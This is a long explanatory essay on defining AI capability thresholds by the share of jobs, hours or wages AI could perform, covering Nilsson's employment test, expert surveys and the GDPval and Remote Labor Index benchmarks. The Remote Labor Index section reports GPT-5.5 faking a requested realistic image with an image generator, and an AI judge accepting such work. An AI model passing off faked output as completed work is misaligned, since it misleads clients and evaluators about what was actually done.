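# Defining AI capability thresholds by the share of jobs AI could perform, and how those thresholds shift

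## What a job-share threshold is and why people use one

A job-share threshold is a level of AI capability defined by the percentage of human work AI could perform, as in "AI can do 10% of jobs." Forecasters, AI companies and government officials use these thresholds to mark points on the way to machines that could do everything people now do for a living. Such a statement is less precise than it sounds because it leaves out the unit being counted, what a system must do to count as able to do a job, and which year's jobs are meant. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree over whether it had reached 10%.

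The share AI could perform depends on whether it is measured in occupations, jobs or work. In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 workers in 20 occupations, an AI system might be able to do all the work of two small occupations that employ five people in total. It could then do 10% of the occupations but only 0.5% of the jobs. A different system that could do a tenth of each worker's work, but no one's whole job, could do 10% of the work and 0% of the jobs.

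The meaning of "can" varies just as much. A system that drafts a usable contract in one of three attempts, with a lawyer checking for failures, can draft contracts in some sense, but a law firm deciding whether to hire a junior associate uses a stricter definition.

The share of jobs that machines could perform also depends on the date of the job list. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines for every task the Greeks did 3,500 years ago, such as herding sheep, making pots, weaving tunics and repairing carts. Brynjolfsson uses the example to argue that the Greeks would have gained a life of leisure but still lived far worse than we do, because most of the value created since then comes from goods they never had. The same machines could perform 100% of the jobs on a list from that time, but only a very small share of those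 on a modern list.

### Tasks, occupations and jobs

A task is a type of work, such as reading a mammogram. An occupation is a named set of tasks, such as radiologist. A job is one person's position in an occupation, so six radiologists at a hospital hold six jobs in one occupation. The words "job" and "occupation" are interchangeable in everyday speech and in most of the definitions below.

Most estimates of how much work AI could do start from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US government database of occupations and the tasks each involves. Brynjolfsson uses it to show that doing one task well is far from doing a whole job. When he wrote, O*NET listed 27 tasks for a radiologist. He argued that AI might already read mammograms better than a person but was not much good at the other 26 tasks, which include comforting a worried patient. O*NET also describes the features of each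 occupation, which researchers use to look for patterns in which work gets automated. *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) compared 251 such features with 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. The 25 most informative features accounted for about 55% of the variation in those reports.

### What a threshold is for

A job-share threshold is one kind of capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability that people use to date a forecast, compare predictions or trigger a rule. The forecast "human-level AI by 2030" can't be judged true or false until someone defines what would count as human-level. People who bet on forecasts tend to see this quickly. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. They published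 detailed terms along with their arguments, as Nilsson (2010) recounts in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, a history of the field.

Comparing forecasts also requires a shared threshold. If one forecaster expects human-level AI in 2028 and another expects it in 2045, they may disagree about the pace of research, or one may mean software that can do office work while the other means a robot that can do plumbing. Without a shared threshold, readers can't tell which explanation is right.

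Rules depend even more on thresholds. In its 2018 Charter, the AI company OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping another safety-conscious project if that project came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. How much that promise binds OpenAI depends on its definition of AGI, which sets a threshold for the work AI can do.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and an early leader in AI research, gave the job-share threshold its clearest early form in 2005. His *AI Magazine* article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" used jobs to measure AI capability. In a mid-1980s paper, he had already argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil and that people should welcome it.

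Nilsson's article proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass by being able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a judge converses with hidden players, and a machine does well if the judge takes it for a human. Nilsson measured progress toward passing his own test as "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines", in a passage that the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future technologies, has reprinted at length. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes him as interested in whether a machine could do the useful things people do, not in whether it could fool anyone. Because his test gives partial credit, people can set thresholds such as 10% or 50% of jobs.

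Nilsson printed a sample of 22 jobs from America's Job Bank, which had more than 1,500 entries according to his slides for a Stanford class, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008). The sample includes financial examiner, paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, geographer, and marriage and family counselor. Some of these jobs take years of training, and others take almost none. At least eight of the 22 are mainly physical, so a program without a body, however capable, would fail at more than a third of the sample.

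Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard, and he replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" Humans do all of those jobs, so a machine that cannot do them is not at human level. In his 2010 book, he expected researchers to keep pursuing human-level AI because employers will always want something cheaper than a person, and because scientists who study the brain will keep building working models of what it does.

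Pat Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who had called the Turing test "a burden to the field", rejected human-level AI as a goal. They pointed out that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds and that the world has no shortage of humans. Nilsson's economic argument is a fair answer to the second point, since workers can be plentiful and still expensive. But it explains why people will try to automate jobs, and leaves open whether the share of jobs automated is a good measure of AI's value.

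Nilsson saw that a collection of 1,500 separate programs, each hand-built for one occupation, would score 100% on his test, though nobody would call any single program in it intelligent. He therefore argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs humans do, starting from a modest but broad set of built-in abilities. He called such systems "habile", and in 1996 he had set the challenge of building one. It would be a robot that ran errands in an ordinary office building, learned tasks its builders had not foreseen, and worked for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming.

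In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted Nilsson's goal as the best that researchers could agree on at that stage. The goal excludes systems like IBM's Watson, which had just beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but would have needed substantial reprogramming to do insurance or call-centre work. How AI reaches a given percentage of jobs affects how soon a forecaster should expect it to reach the rest. If engineers reached 10% by building one program per job, the next 10% will probably take about as much effort again, or more. If a single system learned to do that 10%, the other 90% may be closer than it seems.

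In an essay on how to define AGI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ranked Nilsson's employment test as apparently the hardest of four candidates. The others were a version of the Turing test, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, and earning a university degree as a student. MIRI suggested that one might run the employment test by drawing up a fixed list of economically important jobs and writing a vocational exam for each, modelled on the written and driving exams for a US commercial driving licence. It conceded that this is a little unfair, because probably no single person could pass all the exams, but argued that an AGI, with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep, ought to be able to train for them far faster than a person could.

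### Later definitions

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is stricter than Nilsson's because "outperform" requires more than acceptable work, but looser because "most" could mean anything above half. The Charter doesn't specify whether to measure that share by hours, wages or occupations.

One forecast that circulated online in 2026 defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do "90% of knowledge work jobs" and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. A reader who was keen to bet against it first wanted to know what counts as knowledge work, and whether to count every individual position or every type of job. Another asked whether a plumber is a knowledge worker. (Plumbers need to know a great deal, and they also need to fit under a house.)

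The drop-in remote worker, a more concrete idea, is an AI system that an employer could give a remote employee's job, with about as much context and oversight as a human contractor gets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the phrase in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 AI could take over nearly all cognitive work, which he described as "all jobs that could be done remotely". Others can set a lower threshold, such as AI that could fill 10% or 50% of remote jobs.

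One advantage of this definition is that "remote" makes it fairly clear which jobs count. *Consequences of automating remote work*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes any work that a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. Another advantage is that "drop-in" provides a standard for "can", because most managers know roughly how much help a new contractor needs. Someone still has to judge whether AI meets that standard. A participant in the forecasting market *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* worried that the appointed judge planned to defer to Aschenbrenner, who has a modest incentive to find that his own prediction came true. The remote jobs on offer will also change as firms hand parts of them to AI.

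Whether an AI system meets the threshold can depend on which of these wordings is used. Suppose software can do every remote job as well as a good employee but can't do physical tasks such as washing dishes. It is a drop-in remote worker in Aschenbrenner's full sense and very likely meets the 90% threshold for knowledge work, but it fails Nilsson's test. Whether it satisfies OpenAI's Charter depends on how much of the economy's value one assigns to work done by hand and in person. None of the four wordings specifies which year's jobs count.

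### Why people measure AI by work

Test scores are easier to collect than evidence about jobs, but they have a poor record as signs of general ability. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Machines later beat the best players, and some 15 years after that, MIRI noted that AGI still seemed decades away. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe reported on a student project, a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average on some IQ tests but could do nothing else.

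The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, explains that this keeps happening because designers of human tests assume that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A person who does well on a vocabulary test can usually do many other things too, but we can't infer the same about a machine.

Doing a job is harder to fake than passing a test. Most jobs mix several kinds of task, including dull ones that no test designer would think to include, and an employer who pays for the result has a reason to notice when it is bad. Jobs also connect AI to things that people outside the field already care about, such as wages, tax revenue and what to study. For these reasons, surveys of AI experts often ask about jobs as well as abilities, and *Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay on how to recognise human-level AI, replaces the question of whether AI can think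 with "can it hold down a job?"

But Davis also observes that a new technology often transforms the whole process it enters instead of doing what people did before. This counts against the employment test too, because a machine can be enormously useful without being able to fill any existing job, and a job-share threshold will understate its usefulness.

Nilsson expected many of the jobs of his day to disappear, as buggy-whip making had. Partly for that reason, he proposed testing whether we have the capability to automate a job, whether or not anyone has done so. Slow adoption by employers doesn't affect the result of such a test, but the list of jobs still changes in response to AI. As people hand over the work that machines do well, they spend their own time on work that machines still do badly and on work that nobody did before. The same 10% threshold can therefore represent a different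 level of capability each year, and often a higher one.

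## Share of what: jobs, tasks, hours or wages

Some people measure the share of work AI could do by counting whole jobs. Others add up tasks and weight each one by the hours it takes or the wages paid for it. For the same AI system, these methods can give answers as far apart as 20% and 80%.

### Four measures and one example

Every measure starts from an estimate of how much of each occupation's work AI could do. For each occupation, let n be the number of workers, h the hours each works in a year, w each worker's yearly wage, and a the fraction of their working time spent on tasks AI could do. The symbol Σ means a sum over all occupations.

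The strictest measure is the share of workers whose entire job AI could do:

whole jobs = (Σ n, for occupations where a = 1) ÷ (Σ n)

A looser version includes a job once AI could do some chosen fraction q of it:

jobs at q = (Σ n, for occupations where a is at least q) ÷ (Σ n)

If q is one half, the measure is the share of jobs in which AI could do at least half the work. Setting q to a tenth gives a much larger share, and setting it to 1 gives the whole-jobs measure again.

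The other two measures give credit for parts of jobs:

hours share = Σ (n × h × a) ÷ Σ (n × h)

wage share = Σ (n × w × a) ÷ Σ (n × w)

The wage formula treats every hour of a person's work as equally valuable. This is a simplification, since a hospital pays a surgeon the same hourly rate for paperwork as for surgery, even though it hires the surgeon to operate.

An example economy has five occupations with equal numbers of workers, who all work the same hours and divide them evenly among their tasks. Wages are in thousands of dollars a year.

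| Occupation | Tasks AI can do | Wage | Wage for the part AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| B | 60% | 40 | 24 |
| C | 60% | 60 | 36 |
| D | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| E | 0% | 80 | 0 |
| Total | | 300 | 100 |

The same AI system then gets five different scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole jobs | A only, 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Work, by wages | 100 ÷ 300 | 33% |
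| Work, by hours | (100% + 60% + 60% + 20% + 0%) ÷ 5 | 48% |
| Jobs where AI can do most tasks | A, B and C, 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Jobs where AI can do at least a tenth of tasks | A, B, C and D, 4 of 5 | 80% |

Estimates of 20% and 80% could both be correct for this system, depending on which share is measured. The wage share is lower than the hours share because the AI can do more of the work of lower-paid people. If A and D swapped wages, the wage share would rise to 55%, although the AI would be no more capable.

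The measures also respond differently to progress. Suppose the AI improves until it can do 90% of the tasks in B and C. The hours share rises from 48% to 60% and the wage share from 33% to 43%, but all three job counts stay the same. If the AI then learns to do the last 10% of tasks in those two occupations, the share of whole jobs rises from 20% to 60%, while the hours share rises only to 64%. Someone who tracks only whole jobs could see no change for years and then a sudden jump, even if the technology improved steadily.

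When everyone works the same hours, the hours share equals the average of "jobs at q" over all values of q from 0 to 1. In the example, "jobs at q" is 80% for q up to 0.2, 60% from 0.2 to 0.6, and 20% from 0.6 to 1, so the average is 48%. Readers can calculate the hours share if a researcher publishes the whole curve, but not from a single point such as "80% of jobs", which could describe a very weak system or a very strong one.

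### The same spread in published estimates

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) gave the widely quoted estimate that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they used O*NET descriptions to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, choosing only occupations they felt confident about. They labelled an occupation automatable if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks. They then trained a statistical model on these labels and on nine O*NET ratings of things that were hard for machines, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and 47% of workers were in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

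That 0.7 is the estimated chance that computers could do the whole occupation, not a share of its tasks. The 47% is therefore closest to the whole-jobs measure, but it relies on an estimated probability instead of a yes or no. The total counts every worker in an occupation that scores 0.71 but none in one that scores 0.69. In tests, the model reproduced the researchers' labels well, which suggests that their judgements were consistent but doesn't show whether they were correct. Frey and Osborne gave no firm date, only "perhaps a decade or two", and did not try to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate.

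The estimate is now best read as a record of what informed people expected in 2013. Frey and Osborne put most arts and media occupations at low risk because the work requires social intelligence, and most science and engineering occupations because it requires creativity. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, list poets, lyricists and creative writers among the 25 US occupations most exposed to AI, along with statisticians and computer programmers. (Exposure is a looser standard than full automation, but the order has clearly changed.)

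Other researchers, such as Arntz and colleagues (2017), modelled automation task by task and then added up the results for each occupation. In a review of such work, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) noted that occupations tend to mix exposed and unexposed tasks, so AI tools could rarely do nearly all of an occupation's work. If that is right, a count of fully automatable jobs based on tasks should be well below one based on labels for whole occupations, even for the same machines.

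Eloundou and colleagues made a task-based estimate for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether access to such a model would cut the time a person needs for each of 19,265 O*NET tasks by at least half, with no loss of quality. A task counted as exposed if the model could save that much time, either alone or with additional software built on top of it. The main score gave full credit to tasks that needed only the model and half credit to those that also needed the software. By that score, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half.

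The 80% and the 19% come from the same ratings and differ only in the choice of q. The definition of exposure makes just as large a difference. According to the human raters, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the chatbot alone, but up to 49% did when software-dependent tasks received full credit. The main score gives those tasks half credit, so an occupation in which AI could speed up every task, but only with extra software, scores exactly 50%. The raters were judging language models like those available in ChatGPT before GPT-4, so these figures don't reflect later models.

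*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) used wages as weights. It matched more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills that 923 US occupations require, and treated a skill as automatable if a language model could use an existing tool to perform it. In computing and technology occupations, such skills accounted for 2.2% of all US wages. Including administrative, financial and professional work raised the figure to 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion. The index left out robots, so it counted no physical work as automatable, but the total still included the wages of people who do physical work.

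The 11.7% wage share counts parts of jobs as well as whole ones, so it does not mean that AI could do 11.7% of jobs. Chopra and colleagues expect financial analysts, for example, to keep their jobs while AI takes on much of their document processing. They also say that current AI can perform about 16% of classified labour tasks, but the appendix they cite for this number describes their data and does not show how they derived the number. The 16% therefore deserves less weight than the 11.7%.

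The result also depends on which workforce one counts. On the narrower technology measure, the same set of tools covers 4.2% of wage value in Washington State and 0.2% in Guam, because many more people in Washington write software for a living. A threshold of "10% of jobs" with no country specified allows the same kind of difference.

Weighting jobs by their wages can raise or lower an estimate. Frey and Osborne found that low-wage occupations were the most likely to be automatable, so wage weights would probably lower their 47% estimate. Ten years later, Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure to language models tended to rise with wages, so wage weights would probably raise their estimates. A forecaster who switches from jobs to wages therefore needs to know which kind of AI the estimate covers.

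### Weighting tasks by time

The example assumed that every task in a job takes equally long, but tasks in real jobs take very different amounts of time. If all 27 of the radiologist's tasks in Brynjolfsson's essay count equally, reading mammograms makes up less than 4% of the job, even for a radiologist who spends half the day on it.

Researchers have mostly relied on substitutes for time, such as workers' ratings of how important each task is or how often they do it. Eloundou and colleagues gave a task twice the weight if O*NET classed it as "core" to the occupation, and they admitted that some results looked curious, such as a reasonably high exposure score for barbers. A task's importance may not match the time it takes. Barbers rate both sterilising their instruments and cutting hair as highly important, but presumably spend far longer cutting hair, while a professor may spend hours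 on unimportant emails. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the core label explains only 1.3% of the variation in their own estimates of time.

To estimate time directly, they multiplied how often workers do a task by how long it takes on each occasion:

time on a task per day = times per day × hours each time

O*NET surveys provide the first number but not the second. To estimate the second, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.2, compare the tasks in each occupation two at a time and pick the one that takes longer. They turned these answers into a ranking and calculated durations that fit the ranking and add up to a seven-hour day.

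The new weights greatly changed the measured exposure of some occupations. About 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed to AI, including writing treatment plans and keeping records, but these tasks take up only 16% of the therapist's time. For forest and conservation workers, exposure falls from 29% of tasks to about 4% of time, because they spend most of the day on tasks such as cutting trees and driving bulldozers. For actuaries, it rises from 37% of tasks to 89% of time, because calculation and analysis take up most of their day. Of the 25 occupations ranked most exposed under the older weights, 11 dropped off the list. Nine of the 11 were clerical or customer-service occupations. The occupations that joined the list included economists, credit analysts and judicial law clerks.

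These figures are still modelled, because nobody timed the workers. A ranking shows which tasks take longer but not how much longer, so many sets of durations can fit it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the set with the widest gap between the longest and shortest tasks. The most different alternatives they found moved about 1.5 hours of a seven-hour day between tasks, on average across occupations. For 64% of occupations, they had to drop part of the ranking before any set of durations would fit.

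They checked the ranking with 52 people from five occupations. The workers' rankings correlated moderately with the model's, at 0.50 to 0.66 (1 would mean an identical order), about as well as individual workers agreed with their colleagues' combined ranking. But all five were office occupations, such as law and software development, so the check offers little support for the estimates for massage therapists or forest workers. The estimates also describe a typical worker, and two lawyers can spend their days very differently. If people who finish a task quickly also do it more often, multiplying its average duration by its average frequency will overstate the time it takes up.

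I expect the direction of these changes to hold up better than the exact percentages. It is hard to believe, for example, that massage therapists spend 44% of the day on paperwork. A threshold of "10% of working hours" is reasonable in principle, but two careful teams could produce estimates several percentage points apart and so disagree about whether AI had reached it.

### Why doing 90% of the tasks differs from doing the job

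Even if tasks were weighted perfectly by time, the share AI could do would not show whether it could replace the worker. An insurer that dismissed all its actuaries because AI could do 89% of their work would still need people for the actuary's least exposed tasks, which are negotiating terms, explaining contract changes to customers and testifying before public agencies.

The number of jobs lost depends on whether employers can pool the remaining work. If AI can do 90% of the work of ten payroll clerks, one clerk can perhaps do the rest for all ten, and the other nine jobs disappear. Pooling is harder with actuaries, because someone who testifies about a premium has to understand how the insurer calculated it, and people may learn that mainly by doing such calculations. It is also harder where one person has to be present, as in a small shop with one employee. Where employers can't pool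 the remaining work, AI could do the same 90% without eliminating any jobs.

Economists have good reason to treat a job as a list of tasks, because a new technology usually changes how people do particular tasks, and job titles can hide the change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Autor, Levy and Murnane, which found that US work moved away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998. Most of that shift happened within occupations, so counting only job titles would have missed it.

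Employers also reorganise the tasks that make up a job. Frey and Osborne describe how, in the nineteenth century, two men in an artisan's shop made a plough in 11 operations and 118 hours of labour. A mechanised factory divided the work into 97 tasks among 52 workers and needed 3.75 hours of labour per plough. The factory could replace the artisan without a machine that did his whole job. Builders do something similar when they make parts of a house in a factory, where conditions are regular enough for robots. A measure that counts only the existing jobs AI can do from start to finish would miss this kind of change.

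A checklist of tasks may leave out part of a job. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that competent work may require tasks that nobody writes down, and that some tasks depend on earlier ones. If jobs do not break down into tasks, they say, their exposure analysis "would largely be invalidated". In their data, for example, O*NET uses one description, "execute sales or other financial transactions", for both casino cashiers and online merchants. The merchant can do this entirely on a computer, but the cashier has to hand over the money, and many of the raters did not know which occupation they were judging.

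The Iceberg Index makes the related assumption that a skill AI has shown in one occupation will transfer to every other occupation that uses it. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their estimate an upper bound. A database may list document analysis at a bank and at a hospital as the same skill, but someone at the hospital still has to know which of its documents are out of date.

A checklist of tasks is a sensible way to estimate what share of working hours or wages AI could account for, because mistakes about individual tasks can partly cancel out in a large total. It is a poor way to show that AI can do a job, because one missing task may be enough to make that claim false. Tests of AI on real professional work help improve the task ratings, but most of them also take tasks one at a time, so the evidence for a threshold defined by jobs should come from whole jobs.

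### Every task or every occupation

Forecasts depend heavily on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Some were asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their 1,714 answers combined gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the 774 answers combined gave a 50% chance only by 2116, 69 years later.

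This gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The answers were much closer for the early dates. Researchers gave a 10% chance of every task by 2027 and of every occupation by 2037, so most of the disagreement is about how long the final stage of automation will take.

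Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the two questions got different answers, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their final answer later. They most often named computer and mathematical occupations, with 91 mentions, so quite a few of these AI researchers seem to have chosen work similar to their own. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

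The order of the questions seems to me a more likely cause than the instruction about disruption, because few people expect a disruption that would set science back by seven decades. The checklist problem may also contribute, since "every task" can bring to mind a long list of separate, well-defined problems, while "surgeon" brings to mind a person responsible for a patient. But the survey was not designed to separate these explanations, and any of them could be wrong.

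Other changes of wording also affect the forecasts. For the question about every task, some people gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and their aggregate answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their aggregate answer was 34 years away. Grace and colleagues averaged the two approaches because they could not tell which was more accurate.

The next survey in the series, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, brought both 50% dates forward, to 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, which still left a gap of 56 years. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, 1,580 researchers remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. About 10% of those invited had replied, and the organisers thought that researchers at the leading AI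 companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. Because publication took more than 18 months, neither date shows what researchers think today.

Some disagreements remain even when everyone answers the same question. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US workers and staff at the AI company Anthropic whether AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030. More than half of the Anthropic staff expected this, compared with 5% of US workers. The two groups do different jobs, so both could be right about their own work. The wording makes clear that the 80% refers to one person's current work, not to all jobs.

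## What "could perform" means

Asking people whether AI could do 80% of their own work makes it clear whose work counts, but each person still has to decide what "could" requires. That decision involves at least seven conditions, and an AI system can meet some but not others.

### Seven conditions and one bookkeeper

Imagine a bookkeeper at a building-supplies firm who records about 1,000 transactions a month, runs the payroll, chases missing receipts and prepares monthly accounts for the owner. Whether an AI system could do this job depends on quality, reliability, oversight, set-up, cost, physical means and legal permission. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

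The system files 97% of transactions under the right heading. A typical bookkeeper files 98% correctly, and an expert files 99.5% correctly and also notices when the firm has paid a supplier twice. If the firm's bank and the tax authority require only 95%, the system's work is acceptable but still worse than a typical bookkeeper's.

Reliability covers how often the system reaches that quality and what happens when it doesn't. A system that closes the books correctly in 95% of months has a 54% chance of doing so every month for a year. Some errors are easy to catch because the ledger no longer balances. Others, such as recording the owner's holiday as a business trip, leave the ledger balanced and may go unnoticed until an audit.

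If a business owner has to check every entry an AI makes, the owner is still doing part of the bookkeeper's job. But human bookkeepers get some checking too, often from an accountant at the end of the year, so it would be unfair to require AI to work without any. The drop-in remote worker standard allows some checking.

A new bookkeeper needs time to learn the firm's habits, such as which customer pays late by agreement. An AI system needs the same information, as well as access to the bank account and the payroll software. If a consultant has to spend three months preparing the system, people will disagree about whether it can do the job yet.

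A cost comparison combines several of these conditions. The bookkeeper costs the firm $50,000 a year. The software costs $6,000, set-up costs $10,000, and the owner, whose time is worth $100 an hour, spends five hours a week checking the results. The checking costs $26,000 a year, so the first-year total is $42,000 and the firm saves $8,000. If the checking takes seven hours a week, the total rises to $52,400 and the bookkeeper is cheaper.

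Whether AI can act physically matters little for this job. Someone has to open the post and scan paper receipts, but anyone in the office can do that in a few minutes a day. For a plumber, this condition alone would decide whether AI could perform the job.

Legal permission also matters little for bookkeeping, since keeping a firm's books in the US generally requires no licence. But in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, the economists Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) list formally attesting to accounts among the desk tasks that the law reserves for licensed people. They also point out that licensing law does not prevent a doctor from using AI to help interpret a scan, because the doctor still makes the diagnosis. The same law would prevent a hospital from replacing its radiologists with AI.

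Whether AI could perform this bookkeeper's job therefore depends on how the definition treats the two hours a week of the owner's time. The radiologist's case may depend on whether "perform" means helping the radiologist or replacing them.

### Single tasks compared with experts' work

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest tests of AI on professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created its 1,320 tasks from their own past work. The tasks come from 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Each task requires a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file, and takes an expert about seven hours on average.

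For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's work with the human expert's without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess, because xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 83% by March 2026.

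Matching an expert is a high standard, and a lower one gives a very different score. GPT-5 did expert-level work on 39% of the tasks. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review its failures, the reviewers rated only about 29% of them as bad or worse. Most of the rest were usable but weaker than the human's version, and in some cases the reviewers preferred the AI's. GPT-5's work was therefore usable on roughly 80% of the tasks. It would pass a 50% threshold that required usable work, but not one that required expert-level work.

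The experts rated about 3% of the failures as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. These failures occurred in just under 2% of all the tasks. A worker with this record who did one task a day would fail catastrophically about every eleven weeks.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what the work would cost if an expert reviewed each AI product and redid the ones that weren't good enough:

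expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of the review, w the share of products that pass, and H the cost of having the expert do the task from scratch. For GPT-5, the average task works out as follows:

$1 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307

GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert before review, but only 1.18 times cheaper once review and rework were included. The older GPT-4o was more than 5,000 times cheaper before review, but so little of its work passed that using it cost more than having the expert do the work alone.

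By this formula, AI saves money only when w is greater than (M + R) ÷ H, about 24% here. If 83% of products passed and the other costs stayed the same, the total would fall to about $148, more than half of it for review. Further gains in quality would then save little unless people also felt able to check less. The estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, so it probably overstates the savings from AI in fields where such mistakes are expensive. It also leaves out the cost of reviewing human work, which makes it understate the savings.

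GDPval tests set-up and context only lightly, because each request contains nearly everything the model needs. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues removed details such as where to find the data, cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The benchmark also leaves out work that involves talking to other people, using proprietary software or relying on unwritten knowledge. For the bookkeeper, that excludes chasing receipts and probably using the accounting software.

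The 220 graded tasks cover 14% of the O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, so a score of 83% doesn't mean that AI could do 83% of the work in these occupations, let alone fill 83% of the jobs.

### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI can complete an entire freelance project. It uses 240 projects, most of them collected from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each comes with the client's brief, the files needed for the work and the freelancer's finished product. One asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

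Human evaluators judge whether the AI's product meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did and whether a reasonable client would accept it. When Mazeika and colleagues published the index in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%).

Within eight months, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that created the index with the data company Scale AI. Around the start of October 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard kept by Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, with 21.25%, or 51 projects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one project behind.

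Better models account for only part of this rise, because how much AI "could" do also depends on how much effort people put into setting it up. For the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second AI agent to criticise the work until that agent judged it acceptable or the budget ran out, and found that this improved the results.

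Cost also matters. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, not far below the median freelancer's price. If it had spent the full budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, well above the average price of $633. It actually spent less, because many projects finished under the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to pick out the 16% of products worth accepting.

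This checking is hard to automate. The center built an AI judge and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on older models' work. The judge then passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake the realistic picture, and its 3D model was crude. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file. A threshold that relies on AI graders might therefore appear to be met years before AI can do the work.

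### Why one score is near parity and the other is low

GPT-5.4 scored 83% on GDPval, while newer and stronger models score about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, so the gap must come mostly from differences between the tests.

The type of work is probably the largest cause. GDPval consists mainly of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which AI models handle well. The Remote Labor Index has many projects in 3D design, architecture, video and audio. These projects require skilled use of graphical software, and the Center for AI Safety found that AI agents are still weakest at this.

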